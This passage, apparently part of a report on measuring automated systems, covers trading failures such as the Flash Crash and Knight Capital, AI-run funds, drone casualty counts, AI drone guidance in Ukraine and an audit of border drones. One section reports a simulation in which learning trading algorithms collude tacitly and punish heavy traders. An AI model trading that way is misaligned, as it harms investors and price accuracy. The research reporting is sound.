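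The London records show that latency arbitrage races are common, at least in that market. This contradicts Bill Harts, who said in 2016, as head of the industry group Modern Markets Initiative, that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth." He could still argue that electronic markets have cut trading costs by much more than the half a basis point that the races add. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading has made trading cheaper overall.

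Measured spreads already include the cost of races, so subtracting that cost from the fall in spreads would count it twice. Races are a reason to think that investors could have gained more from automation. The worldwide figure for the cost of races rests on nine weeks of trading on one exchange in 2015, and trading speeds and exchange rules have changed since.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

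Hendershott and colleagues warned that they had studied a calm, rising market. They noted that some dealers refused to answer their phones in the 1987 crash, and that firms might switch off their algorithms in a future one. Two years after their working paper, US markets fell sharply and recovered within 36 minutes.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from the official account, a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. According to the report, a mutual fund company started an automated program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

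High-frequency traders and other firms bought the first contracts, and many sold them on. Volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, and the program sold faster as volume rose because its target was tied to volume. The futures price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software stopped futures trading for five seconds at 2:45 p.m., and prices began to recover when trading resumed.

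Individual shares did worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors who had left standing instructions to sell if the price dropped. By about 3:08 p.m., most prices were back to normal.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account behind each futures trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the 2010 Flash Crash but made it worse, because they sold ahead of slower traders as buyers disappeared. The researchers also wanted to estimate what this behavior costs traditional market makers, but the CFTC ended academic access to the data after their first results came out, so nobody outside the industry and its regulators could check the size of that harm.

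The crash and recovery took 36 of the year's approximately 98,000 minutes of regular US share trading. Even if spreads had been 100 times their normal width for all 36 minutes, the average spread over the year's trading minutes would have risen by less than 4%. An advertised annual average could therefore show low trading costs in a year when some people sold shares for less than half their value.

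### Knight Capital on August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how a software update cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed one, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that stopped this code once an order was complete, and did not retest it. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so from August 1 some customers' orders activated the old code on the eighth server.

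Knight received 212 small orders through that server. The router responded by sending millions of orders, which led to about 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. For 37 of the companies, the share price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

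People at Knight had chances to stop the faulty trading. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw the positions growing when trading began, but their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, gave no automatic warnings and couldn't block orders. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old code on those servers too.

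Knight's router operated at the level of autonomy where a system acts and people review its actions afterwards. Such review works only if people can understand the problem and stop the system before the damage grows too large. Testing how well the router chose prices or exchanges would not have exposed the fault, because Knight had installed the software incorrectly.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when its systems mistakenly used test data to quote real prices. The SEC found that Knight had fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

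### Weighing a rare loss against steady savings

Suppose a firm's automated router saves it a hypothetical $50,000 per trading day compared with the previous system. That adds up to $12.6 million over a year of 252 trading days, and after five good years the firm can report $63 million in savings. A $460 million loss like Knight's would wipe out more than 36 years of savings.

The router is worth having only if such losses happen less than once in 9,200 trading days. A clean record can't establish that in any reasonable time. If no losses have occurred, the upper limit on their rate is three divided by the number of observations, as with rare deaths in a small medical pilot. Five clean years (1,260 days) therefore rule out only losses that occur more often than about once in 420 days.

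| Size of the rare loss | Days of savings it cancels | Clean days needed to show that it is rare enough |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 40 | 120 |
| $7.5 million (Knight, October 2011) | 150 | 450 |
| $460 million (Knight, August 2012) | 9,200 | 27,600, or about 110 years |

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from day to day, which isn't true of software that people keep changing. But it shows why limiting the size of a loss is more useful than waiting for a long clean record. The account where Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If it had, the loss could hardly have exceeded a few weeks of the invented savings. US rules already required brokers to have such controls.

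Even then, the firm's calculation would leave out other people's losses. Knight paid for most of its own mistake, but in the Flash Crash, much of the cost fell on small investors who had no part in the program that started the selling.

### Funds run by AI

Knight's router followed fixed instructions. Newer systems choose investments or learn their own trading strategies, and their sellers usually promise higher returns. In careful tests on past data and in short live contests, language-model agents have so far earned little more than the market return, so the records of real funds matter more.

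The best-known example is the AI Powered Equity ETF, a fund that opened in October 2017 and originally used IBM's Watson to choose US shares. By the end of 2024, it had returned far less than the S&P 500. The index is a reasonable comparison because investors could have bought a cheap fund that tracks it instead.

A single fund's returns are weak evidence about AI investing in general. Averages across funds can also mislead, because managers tend to close funds that do badly, and an average of those still open will overstate what investors received. A fund that calls itself AI-run may leave much of the work to people, in which case its returns don't measure how well autonomous trading performs.

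It also takes many years of returns to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose an AI-run fund truly beats its index by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 8 points. The average difference would take about 64 years to reach twice its standard error, the usual minimum for ruling out luck. With a 4-point advantage, it would still take 16 years. The underlying model would have changed many times by then, so two or three years of returns are weak evidence for or against giving the fund more freedom.

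### Algorithms that learn to collude

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning algorithms would compete. In their simulated market, several algorithms had private information about an asset's value, and each learned by trial and error which trades earned the most. When traders compete on such information, they buy or sell heavily, which moves the price toward the asset's true value. If they all hold back, the price stays inaccurate for longer and each earns more.

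The algorithms learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they had no way to communicate. In some conditions, they learned to punish heavy trading. When the price suggested that one of them had traded too heavily, the others also traded heavily for a while, which removed the gain. In other conditions, they all became cautious because they shared a flaw in how they learned, which made an algorithm abandon bold trades for good after an unlucky one.

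This finding challenges both of the industry's claims, because collusion would make trading more expensive and prices less accurate. It also creates a problem for regulators, because competition law usually requires an agreement and there was none between these algorithms.

The evidence comes from a simulation in which simple algorithms had a very long time to learn in a stable market. Real markets have many more traders, and a newcomer could profit by trading more heavily than the colluding firms. But a few firms dominate the fastest trading, as the London races show, and firms that buy similar models may end up trading in similar ways. Nobody has shown that algorithms in a real stock market have learned to collude in this way.

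### What financial authorities have not measured

The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. This would be a larger version of the 2010 flash crash, when separate trading programs reacted to one another. To estimate the risk, authorities would need to know how much trading AI systems do, which models firms use and how similar the systems' decisions are.

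National financial authorities mostly don't know how many AI trading systems are running or how many days they have run. Without those figures, nobody can work out how often the systems fail, even after a failure has happened. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the authorities' work, reported in October 2025 that most of them were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance. They had incomplete data and no agreed definitions, and they found it hard to judge how far firms depended on the same few suppliers.

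## Drones measured in war

Unlike the financial authorities, the US military has counted what its systems do, but it keeps most of the counts secret. So outsiders test claims about drones against news reports, a few official totals and the notes of people who fought. American officials have long claimed that drones spare civilians, and Ukrainian developers now claim that AI guidance makes attack drones hit their targets far more often, with a person choosing the target in both cases.

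### Official and independent counts of civilian deaths

John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in June 2011 that US strikes had not caused "a single collateral death" in ten months. In February 2013 Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that drone strikes "typically" caused single-digit civilian casualties each year. In a speech that May, Obama called conventional airpower far less precise than drones and promised that no strike would go ahead without near-certainty that it would not kill or injure civilians. In *Rethinking the Drone War*, Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) compared such statements with outside counts and found that nearly every other estimate was much higher.

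The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London non-profit, compiles one of those counts from news reports, leaked documents and its own fieldwork. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, the Bureau counted 84 to 193 civilian deaths in 2010 and 52 to 146 in 2011. The lowest figures total 136 deaths. If they are right, Brennan's statement could be true only if all of those deaths fell in the 14 months of 2010 and 2011 that it did not cover.

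The Obama administration published its own totals through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (ODNI, 2016) covers 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and December 2015. It reports 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths. The outside estimates of non-combatant deaths that ODNI cites for the same period run from just over 200 to slightly more than 900, so the lowest is nearly twice the highest official figure. The official range averages 9 to 17 deaths a year, which is hard to reconcile with Feinstein's single digits.

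The summary has no breakdown by year, country or weapon. In *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, Zenko presumes that the 473 strikes include strikes by crewed aircraft as well as drones. The figures therefore can't be used to test Brennan's claim about ten particular months, or Obama's claim that drones kill fewer civilians than other aircraft.

ODNI explained the gap between its count and the others by saying that the government has intelligence that may identify some of the dead as fighters when outsiders have counted them as civilians, and that terrorist groups may plant false reports in local media. These are fair points, but Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA who had studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, explains why an official count can also be too low. A crew that mistakes civilians for fighters will report dead fighters, and aerial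 cameras are unlikely to reveal the mistake afterwards. In July 2008, US airstrikes hit a group of people walking to a wedding in the Afghan district of Deh Bala, and a military spokesman denied that any civilians had died. The military acknowledged dozens of civilian casualties only after local people found and identified the bodies.

Outside counts also contain errors. Lewis notes that some reports exaggerate the toll of the most publicised strikes, and that journalists had little access to Pakistan's tribal areas, so they may have missed other deaths. For drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2013, he considered 400 to 600 civilian deaths a reasonable range. Pakistan's government had given that estimate to a United Nations investigator, though Pakistani officials thought it was probably too low.

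### How the denominator changes the verdict

Lewis calculated three rates for the Pakistan strikes, one from the Bureau's data and two from those of the New America Foundation, a US think tank. New America classes the dead as civilians, militants or people of unknown status. Lewis calculated one of its rates with the 198 people of unknown status and the other without them. He thought they should count as civilians because the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. All the figures in the table use minimum death counts.

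| Drone strikes in Pakistan, 2004–13 | Bureau | New America, confirmed civilians only | New America, unknown dead added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 383 | 370 | 370 |
| Civilians killed | 416 | 258 | 456 |
| Strikes that killed civilians | 75 | 32 | 75 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Share of strikes that killed civilians | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Civilians killed per strike that killed any | 5.5 | 8.1 | 6.1 |

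Adding the unknown dead more than doubles the share of strikes that killed civilians. It also lowers the average toll of those strikes from 8.1 to 6.1, because the 43 extra strikes had smaller tolls. A critic and a defender of the campaign could accurately cite different rates from this table.

Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* objects to counting every unknown person as a civilian. The legal presumption applies to an attacker's conduct before firing, and it is very unlikely that all 198 people were civilians. The true rates for New America's data therefore probably lie between the last two columns.

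Lewis found a similar problem in comparisons between weapons. He used classified data to analyse US air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, and published the main result in a military journal. According to Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*, drone strikes were about ten times more likely than strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties, but the number of casualties per incident was about the same for both.

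The two results are consistent once the terms are clear. *Playing a blinder*, a post about drone warfare on the blog Geographical Imaginations, gives Lewis's explanation of them, which the blogger obtained after the Pentagon had declined to provide one. An engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that causes civilian casualties. The figures below are invented because the real ones are secret.

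| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 10,000 | 500 |
| Incidents | 100 | 50 |
| Civilian casualties | 400 | 200 |
| Incidents per 100 engagements | 1 | 10 |
| Casualties per incident | 4 | 4 |

In this example, drones are ten times as likely as crewed aircraft to harm civilians each time they fire, do the same damage in each incident that harms civilians, and cause half as many casualties overall. An officer choosing which aircraft to send after a target needs the rate per engagement, while someone studying the total harm of the war needs the number of casualties. The rate per incident is the least useful for choosing a weapon because it leaves out every strike that harmed nobody.

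*The Guardian* confused two of these measures. Its article on the study, reproduced in Daily Kos' *Drone strikes more deadly to civilians than fighter jets by a magnitude*, reported that drone strikes had "caused 10 times more civilian casualties" than crewed aircraft. Lewis said explicitly that his figure did not mean this, because drones and crewed aircraft had carried out very different numbers of engagements. A later UN count also suggests that drones caused a small share of the harm. The UN mission in Afghanistan, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties*, documented 15 civilian deaths and 7 injuries from drones in the first half of 2013, less than 1% of all civilian casualties in the war.

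### What Lewis concluded about training and procedure

The tenfold difference doesn't prove that drones are worse weapons. Commanders may have given them harder targets, or used crewed aircraft more often where soldiers on the ground could confirm who was there. Without the classified data, nobody outside the military can compare similar missions. Counting deaths by type of aircraft can also hide a drone crew's part in an attack by crewed aircraft. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew wrongly identified three civilian vehicles as a Taliban convoy, and helicopters then attacked them, killing 15 to 21 people.

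Lewis concluded that civilian casualties depend on the whole process around a strike, including training, planning, checking the damage and learning from mistakes, and he did not blame the drone itself. In Afghanistan, most incidents began with misidentification. Troops took farmers digging ditches for men planting bombs, or assumed that anyone near a fighter was a fighter too. A more accurate missile does not prevent those errors. According to CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, the military's failure to deal with factors other than the aircraft raised the risk to civilians from drones, despite the drones' technical advantages.

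Better procedures seem to have reduced casualties elsewhere. In Iraq in 2005 and 2006, the US commander Peter Chiarelli had his forces study why troops fired on people they mistook for threats, and civilian casualties fell significantly. In Afghanistan, officers had investigated each bad strike separately, and the same mistakes kept happening. In 2010 an independent team studied several years of incidents together. Commanders changed their orders for air operations in response, and incidents became less deadly. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the wars may explain part of the improvement.

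The record in Pakistan supports the same conclusion. By the Bureau's count, 64% of drone strikes before 2008 killed civilians. The share fell to 34% in 2008 and 2009 and to about 13% from 2010. Just Security's reviewer complained that Lewis should have emphasized 2013, when civilian deaths in Pakistan were close to zero. The United States used armed drones throughout, so much of the change must have come from how it chose targets and when it fired, or from better missiles and cameras. If targeting and firing procedures account for most of the change, an air force could get much of the benefit by applying the same care to its crewed aircraft.

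### The "thirty times" estimate

Zenko and Wolf calculated that a drone strike was roughly thirty times more likely than a crewed airstrike to kill a civilian. They published the figure in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and acknowledged that no fully reliable data existed.

The two groups of strikes came from different wars. The data for crewed aircraft came from the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria and from airstrikes in Afghanistan. The drone figures were averages of counts from three organizations, including the Bureau and New America, that track US strikes in places such as Pakistan and Yemen. A strike in a conventional campaign and a covert strike in a remote village differ in the kind of target, the quality of the intelligence and the presence of friendly troops. Any of these differences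 could change the risk to civilians, whatever the aircraft.

Civilian deaths from drones and crewed aircraft were also counted differently. For Iraq and Syria, Zenko and Wolf averaged the Pentagon's estimate of civilian deaths with that of Airwars, a group that monitors local reports. The Pentagon had at first said it knew of no civilian casualties there. In January 2015, after more than a thousand strikes, it announced that it had looked into 18 allegations and found 13 not credible. Averaging in a very low official figure makes crewed aircraft look safer, and the drone figure included no such official count. The total for Iraq and Syria also covered all coalition airstrikes, and drones may have carried out some of them.

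Lewis's tenfold estimate is better evidence because it compares strikes by one military in one country over one year. But he warned against expecting the same ratio elsewhere. Together with the Pakistan counts, his study gives good reason to reject the claim that drones automatically spare civilians, though it doesn't show that drones are generally more dangerous to civilians than crewed aircraft.

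### One drone team's log in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine are much smaller and cheaper than the American ones. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a quadcopter that carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive, and an operator wearing video goggles steers it into the target. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak army officer, published the results of the team he served with for six months as a volunteer.

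His team succeeded on 43% of the sorties it flew, meaning that the drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded. That figure leaves out requests the team declined because of bad weather, technical faults or jamming, the radio noise that cuts the link between operator and drone. Counting those requests, the success rate was between 20% and 30%, which implies that the team declined roughly three to five of every ten.

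Most of the successful strikes added little, usually because a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already struck the target. In fewer than 10% of its missions, the team accomplished something that only an FPV drone could do, such as hitting a target no other weapon could reach.

A sortie cost about $500 in materials, and a mortar shell less than $100. At a 43% success rate, each successful strike cost about $1,160 in drones. If only 5 of every 100 sorties did something a mortar could not, each of those strikes cost about $10,000. That may still be cheap for destroying a tank, but a commander should compare it with the cost of other precision weapons, not with the $500 cost of one drone.

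An expert interviewed for the Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* disputes conclusions like Jajcay's. Referring to a "representative from the Armed Forces of the Slovak Republic", the expert argues that members of detached teams, who work outside the army's normal system for coordinating fire, misjudge what drones contribute. One team in one sector is a small sample, but Jajcay's team received requests from higher command and often followed up mortar strikes, so it was not working entirely alone.

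The Centre also cites a far more favourable figure from July 2025. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drone units, made up 2.2% of the armed forces' personnel but accounted for about a third of the Russian soldiers killed or wounded on Ukrainian territory. That figure measures results per soldier, while Jajcay's measures results per sortie. Both could be accurate, and results per soldier may matter more to a country with too few soldiers. The per-soldier figure still doesn't isolate the drones' contribution, since other units may have found the targets or hit them first.

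### The claim for AI guidance

Jamming was the largest single cause of failure in Jajcay's log. Enemy jammers caused 31% of sorties to fail, and Ukraine's own jammers and interference from other drones accounted for about another 6%. AI terminal guidance is meant to solve this. After the operator finds and confirms a target, software on the drone steers the last stretch without the radio link.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that such guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Its evidence is that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on the figures. CSIS doesn't give the number of flights or any dates, describe the targets, or say who counted the hits. Some of the interviewees work for companies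 that sell the guidance systems.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10% to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%. Measured against the skilled pilots, a rate of 70% to 80% would be an improvement of about 1.4 to 2.7 times, not the "three to four times" that CSIS reports. Software that can turn a poor pilot into a good one is valuable to an army short of trained pilots, and CSIS says that soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less. But a unit that already has good pilots should expect a smaller gain.

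The definition of success may differ too. With current guidance, a drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at a weak point where the explosion would destroy it. CSIS does not say whether a drone that arrives but fails to explode counts as a success. About 10% of the sorties in Jajcay's log ended that way, so counting them would have raised his team's success rate from 43% to 53%.

Jajcay's log allows a rough check of the 70% to 80% success rate CSIS reports. Jamming and interference caused 37 of every 100 sorties to fail, and his team succeeded in 43 of the other 63, or 68%. If guidance had prevented all the jamming and interference failures, and those flights had then done as well as the rest, the team's overall rate would have risen from 43% to 68%. Guidance might also prevent some piloting errors, so 70% to 80% is possible, but for this team it would have required nearly perfect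 protection from jamming. Terminal guidance works only once the drone can see its target, so it can't help a drone that loses contact earlier in the flight unless another system keeps it on course.

Reports from units and manufacturers in 2025 were mixed. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* summarises an article in which developers claimed an 80% hit rate for their drones. The commander of a National Guard drone unit, who gave his name as Michael, said his unit had tested the technology a couple of times with "quite inconclusive" results. The target had to stand out clearly from its background. He thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80%, and he expected the software to be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

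The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale by early June 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the guidance for almost two years called it "raw". He said it had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Some of the companies CSIS interviewed claimed ranges of a kilometre or more. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The favourable figures may therefore come from a small number of units with better equipment or easier targets.

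Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Ukrainian forces adopted AI guidance on large numbers of FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Since spring 2026, the fixed-wing drones have been attacking Russian supply convoys far behind the front. Axe thinks AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. The mid-2025 doubts about scale are certainly out of date. Such wide use suggests the guidance works, since armies don't usually buy large amounts of equipment that doesn't. But Axe gives no success rates, and widespread use can't show whether the true rate is 40% or 80%.

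A comparison with an ordinary radio-controlled drone can't show whether AI guidance is the best way to beat jamming, because both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't affect the cable, and a person steers the drone all the way. According to Jajcay, a drone with 10 kilometres of cable costs about twice as much as a radio drone and is harder to fly, and the cable can snag. CSIS describes a guidance module that costs only $50 to $100. The marginal benefit of the extra autonomy is its advantage over the best drone that a person still steers, which on some parts of the front will be the one with the cable.

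A drone unit could measure the effect of the guidance fairly easily by switching it on for a random half of its sorties, using the same pilots throughout, and logging every request, including those the unit declined. Each unit flies often enough to get an answer within weeks, before the enemy's countermeasures and the software have changed too much.

### More accurate strikes and more of them

Even a real improvement in accuracy can lead to more civilian deaths if the number of strikes grows. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill 40 civilians. Better weapons then halve the deaths per strike, from 0.4 to 0.2, and the army, now able to find and hit more targets, carries out 500 strikes. These kill 100 civilians, 2.5 times as many as before, though the army could truthfully announce that it had halved civilian deaths per strike.

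Attacks multiplied during the drone campaign in Pakistan, contrary to an assumption in Arkin's case for autonomous weapons. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted more than three civilian deaths per strike under President George W. Bush and fewer than one under Obama, who ordered many more strikes.

Shereshevsky explains why AI is likely to raise the number. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy forces but don't require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find or strike every lawful target. An AI system that quickly generates targets removes that limit. Even if every strike were lawful, the destruction could be far greater. He suggests that the law could presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He also warns that an enemy might respond by hiding more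 of its forces among civilians.

He acknowledges that his argument is theoretical. Nobody knows whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without AI. Additional precise strikes might also replace artillery that would have killed more people, so total deaths could fall even as drone strikes increased. To settle the question for a particular war, researchers would need to estimate how the army would have fought without the system, and armies rarely publish the plans and ammunition records that would help.

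In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett cite reports of around 1,700 civilian deaths in the war in Iran as a reason to doubt that AI has made targeting more precise. That total can't show what AI contributed without a comparison to a campaign fought without it. Their stronger argument is that a strike counts as precise if the missile lands where its operators aimed, even if they aimed at the wrong building.

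### Do people defer to AI targets?

The number of strikes also depends on how many of the AI's suggestions people approve. Legal scholars assume that automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough thought, will lead people to approve them uncritically. Other research has found the opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust machines when the stakes are high.

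In the experiment mentioned earlier, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were most reluctant to rely on the AI system when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Their reluctance disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information.

The experiment helps correct a common assumption, but it measured willingness to approve, not whether people caught the AI's mistakes. Its participants also faced no enemy, no commander waiting for targets and no real deaths. Shereshevsky warns that it is one study with clear limitations. The result for detailed information is worrying because people may approve an AI system's targets as readily as an officer's if the system supplies enough detail, and the number of strikes can then grow with the number of suggestions.

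Time also limits review. Dorsey and Moffett write that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour. *Newsweek*, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports that the military's Maven system helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If one person needed half an hour to check each target, checking 1,000 a day would require about 21 people on duty at all times, and checking 1,000 an hour would require 500.

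### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Reports of the death toll range from 150 to 175. The strike did not involve drones, but it bears on how the US military selected its targets.

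President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. By June 19 the investigation was in its final stages (KABC, *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026). CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On July 13, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). *Newsweek* reports that the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26.

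Public knowledge of the causes comes mainly from unnamed officials. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators in an unreleased internal review had found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI all contributed. Erfan, whose newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, relays that report under a headline that the Pentagon blames AI. This overstates the evidence, because AI was one of several reported factors and the Pentagon has not published any conclusion.

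Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

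Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. If the military's records still listed the building as a military site, the software could have worked as designed and still recommended the school as a target. People working from the same records might have made the same mistake. The overreliance allegation is that the military used AI for work that had taken human analysts hours, during which someone might have noticed the school. In that case, the harm would have come from the time saving that armed forces advertise as a benefit of AI.

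Investigators could test this by finding out how the building got onto the target list, how old the imagery was, what the system displayed about the building, and how long a person reviewed the target before approving the strike. They could also give the same file to analysts working without AI and count how many spotted the school. But studying one strike wouldn't show how often such errors occur. For that, the Pentagon would have to publish how many targets its staff approved with AI's help and how many of those were wrong.

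## Audits by inspectors and regulators

Some officials can demand the kind of records that the Pentagon has not released about Minab. Most US government departments have an inspector general, who works inside the department but audits it independently of its managers. Inspectors general can read contracts, flight logs and internal plans, and question staff. Outside researchers usually have to rely on what a department chooses to publish.

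In December 2014, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General published an audit of the unarmed Predator B drones that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) flies along the country's borders. *U.S. Customs and Border Protection's Unmanned Aircraft System Program Does Not Achieve* (2014) compares CBP's plans for the drones with its records of what happened. CBP had expected the drones to increase arrests of people crossing illegally and to cut the cost of watching the border by 25% to 50% per mile. It also expected them to check alerts from ground motion sensors, so that agents would make fewer wasted trips.

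### What an hour of flying cost

CBP calculated that an hour of drone flight cost $2,468 in the 2013 financial year, while the auditors calculated $12,255. CBP had divided $12.0 million by the 4,880 flight hours in its maintenance system. The auditors divided $62.5 million by the 5,102 hours in CBP's mission records. The table starts from CBP's figure and adds the costs CBP left out, one group at a time.

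| Step | Cost added | Cost per flight hour so far |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's own calculation | $12.0 million | $2,468 |
| Same costs divided by 5,102 hours | none | $2,361 |
| Rest of the maintenance, satellite and fuel costs | $16.1 million | $5,522 |
| Depreciation (the aircraft's loss of value each year) | $7.7 million | $7,021 |
| Operational support and engineering contracts | $5.7 million | $8,144 |
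| Support for a radar that detects people on foot | $1.7 million | $8,478 |
| Overhead at the air bases | $2.1 million | $8,898 |
| Pilots, sensor operators, analysts and other staff | $17.1 million | $12,255 |

Taxpayers pay for both the pilots' salaries and the radar, but CBP left out the salaries because they come from a separate budget and the radar because its intelligence office pays for it.

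About a third of the gap comes from maintenance, satellite and fuel costs, which CBP had counted only in part. CBP used the amounts contractors had billed, while the auditors used the contracts' full value because contractors often bill late. By November 2014, CBP had paid 92% of the value of its three main contracts. Using those payments instead of the contract values lowers the auditors' figure only to about $11,750 an hour.

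CBP also argued that the Defense Department calculates flight costs in a similar way. CBP's figure is a rough guide to what one more hour costs when the aircraft and crews are already in place. Anyone deciding whether to buy more drones needs the full cost, because more drones would need more crews, maintenance and support. The full cost per hour was also high because the drones flew so little and lost value whether or not they flew.

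### Flight hours and arrests

CBP had planned four 16-hour patrols a day, or 23,296 hours a year. The drones flew 5,102 hours, 22% of the plan. CBP attributed the shortfall mainly to a lack of money for staff and spare parts, but the drones also could not fly in thunderstorms, high winds or cloud.

DHS had reported that drone coverage extended to the entire southwest border. According to CBP's records, the 2013 flights concentrated on about 170 of the border's 1,993 miles. CBP objected that it had flown along every stretch, and supplied records of 44.6 hours over California and 3.8 hours over New Mexico. The auditors found that the California flights were on their way to missions at sea.

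CBP credited drones with helping in 2,161 of 120,939 arrests (1.8%) in the Tucson area of Arizona and 111 of 154,453 (0.07%) in the Rio Grande Valley in Texas. These figures could be too low, because CBP credited a drone only if it stayed overhead until agents made the arrest. They could also overstate the drones' contribution, because Border Patrol staff in Arizona told the auditors they would probably have detected the same people with ground equipment. The auditors could not verify the credited arrests.

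CBP replied that detections were a better measure than arrests, and said the radar had detected 18,239 suspected border crossers and smugglers in Arizona. But detections are a surrogate outcome, because they improve border security only if agents act on them and would otherwise have missed the people detected.

The auditors found only six cases in 2013 in which a drone checked a ground sensor alert. They could not test the promised fall in surveillance costs because CBP had not tracked the cost per mile. After eight years, the agency had no performance measures for judging whether the drones worked.

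John Roth, the inspector general, went further than his own auditors. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes him saying he saw "no evidence that the drones contribute to a more secure border". The audit accepts that the drones contribute to border security but concludes that CBP can't prove they are effective. The audit's wording is more accurate, because an agency that doesn't measure effectiveness will have no evidence of a benefit even if there is one.

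### The plan for 14 more drones

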